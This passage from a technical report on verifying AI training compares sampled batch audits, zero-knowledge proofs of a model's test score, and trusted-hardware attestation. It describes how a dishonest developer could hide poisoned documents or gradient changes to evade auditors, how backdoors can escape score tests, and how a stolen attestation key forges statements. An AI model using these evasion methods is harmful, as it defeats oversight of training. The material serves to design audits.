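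These experiments concern outsiders who plant documents on the web, where a developer might collect them by accident. The documents are then part of the committed dataset, so even a full proof of training is valid. But a dishonest developer could also leave the documents out of the digest and add them to the training batches. A full proof would rule this out, but a sampled check might not, and the odds depend on what the auditor samples.

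Suppose the largest of these models trains on 100,000 batches of 2.6 million tokens, and the developer hides one document in each of 250 batches. An auditor who compares 300 complete batches with the digest has a 53% chance of finding a hidden document. Checking 300 random tokens from the whole run instead gives only a 0.05% chance. If the developer puts ten documents into each of 25 batches, the chance of finding one by checking 300 complete batches falls to 7%. Souly and colleagues found that crowding poisoned texts together makes each one less effective only when they make up a large part of a batch, and ten documents would be less than 1% of a batch here.

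Checking the data in every batch may be practical. At about 34 equations per token with Poseidon, tying all 260 billion tokens to the digest would take roughly 9 × 10¹² equations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a single complete step of a Llama-sized model to take about three times as many. Checking every batch would stop the developer from hiding documents in the batches, but the developer could still add the effect of the poisoned documents directly to the gradients in a few steps, which only a check of the computation would reveal. The developer also chooses the training seed in this design, so it can try several seeds before committing to one.

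The design so far covers only the first and largest phase of training, and only models that use all their weights for every token. Nobody has built the extensions needed for reinforcement learning or for models that use only a few of their weights for each token.

### Testing the finished model

The auditor can ask for a proof of what the model can do instead of a proof of how it was trained. zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, proves a committed model's score. The auditor first chooses the measure, such as the average prediction error, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't adjust the model to the test.

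The proof covers one forward pass, so proving time does not depend on how long the training took. For texts of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These times were not measured on one complete proof. They are sums of separate measurements, made on synthetic numbers, of the operations the benchmarks cover. They also leave out the commitment to the weights, which the trainer has to make only once. At the reported rate of about two minutes per billion weights, this would take around half an hour for the largest model.

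A test score can show whether training had the promised effect. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, adapting a model to biomedical text reduced its error on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A hospital that paid for such an adaptation could keep some records back, test the returned model on them, and notice if the server had sent back the original.

But the score doesn't show which records the server used. In the hospital example, the weights (1.1, 1.1) predict 3.3 days for a new patient with features (2, 1), whether the server trained on the two real patients or the invented pair. The score also wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the test texts happened to contain the trigger. The protocol can prove how well the model predicts one particular record, which may hint that the record was in the training set. But this is a membership inference test, and like other such tests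 it has an unknown rate of false alarms.

This check requires the least trust of any in this section. The auditor relies on cryptography alone and never sees the weights. The check works well for confirming that a model performs as promised, but it cannot replace a proof of training for an auditor who cares about the records.

### Trusted hardware

The last option replaces the proof with a signature from a chip. Some processors and graphics cards can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program ran and what it produced. This process is called attestation.

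The hospital could use an enclave as follows:

1. The server loads the agreed training program into the enclave, and the hospital sends its records in encrypted form.
2. The program hashes the records and compares the root with the hospital's digest.
3. It trains on those records with the agreed seed and starting weights.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the hash of the program, the digest, the seed and the hash of the final weights.
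5. The auditor checks the signature and confirms with the manufacturer's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The signed statement can cover all four data claims, and the records stay private. Training uses ordinary arithmetic, and the enclave slows it only slightly. Tying the computation to the digest adds very little time, since hashing a 1 GB dataset outside a proof takes only seconds. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, but say it requires trust in the manufacturer and in the enclave's design.

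The program still has to train on the same records it hashed. If it hashed a file on the server's disk and read the file again for training, the server could swap the file in between. This is the same mistake as proving the digest and the training separately. To prevent it, the program must keep the hashed copy inside the enclave or check each record again when reading it. An auditor has to examine the program to confirm that it does one of these, because the signature would be valid even if it did neither.

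The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one graphics card. The attacker could then sign a false statement that the weights (4, −1) came from the hospital's records, and no auditor could tell it from a real one. Researchers have already broken enclaves on ordinary processors this way. Whoever runs the hospital's server also has plenty of time and physical access to try.

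Large training runs are also harder to attest, because the attestation has to cover thousands of cards and the connections between them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's current enclaves lack both the interface and the speed to hash all the traffic between cards in one machine. Their own design can use trusted hardware in a smaller role, by replacing the auditor's device on the cables with an attested network card. They recommend this only as a first stage, since a well-resourced developer might tamper with the network card's software or its supply chain.

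A hospital and its cloud provider may reasonably trust a chip maker, since both already depend on its products. Such trust is much harder for rival governments that want to verify an agreement on AI. Only a few companies make suitable chips, and each government would have to believe that the maker had not given the other side a key.
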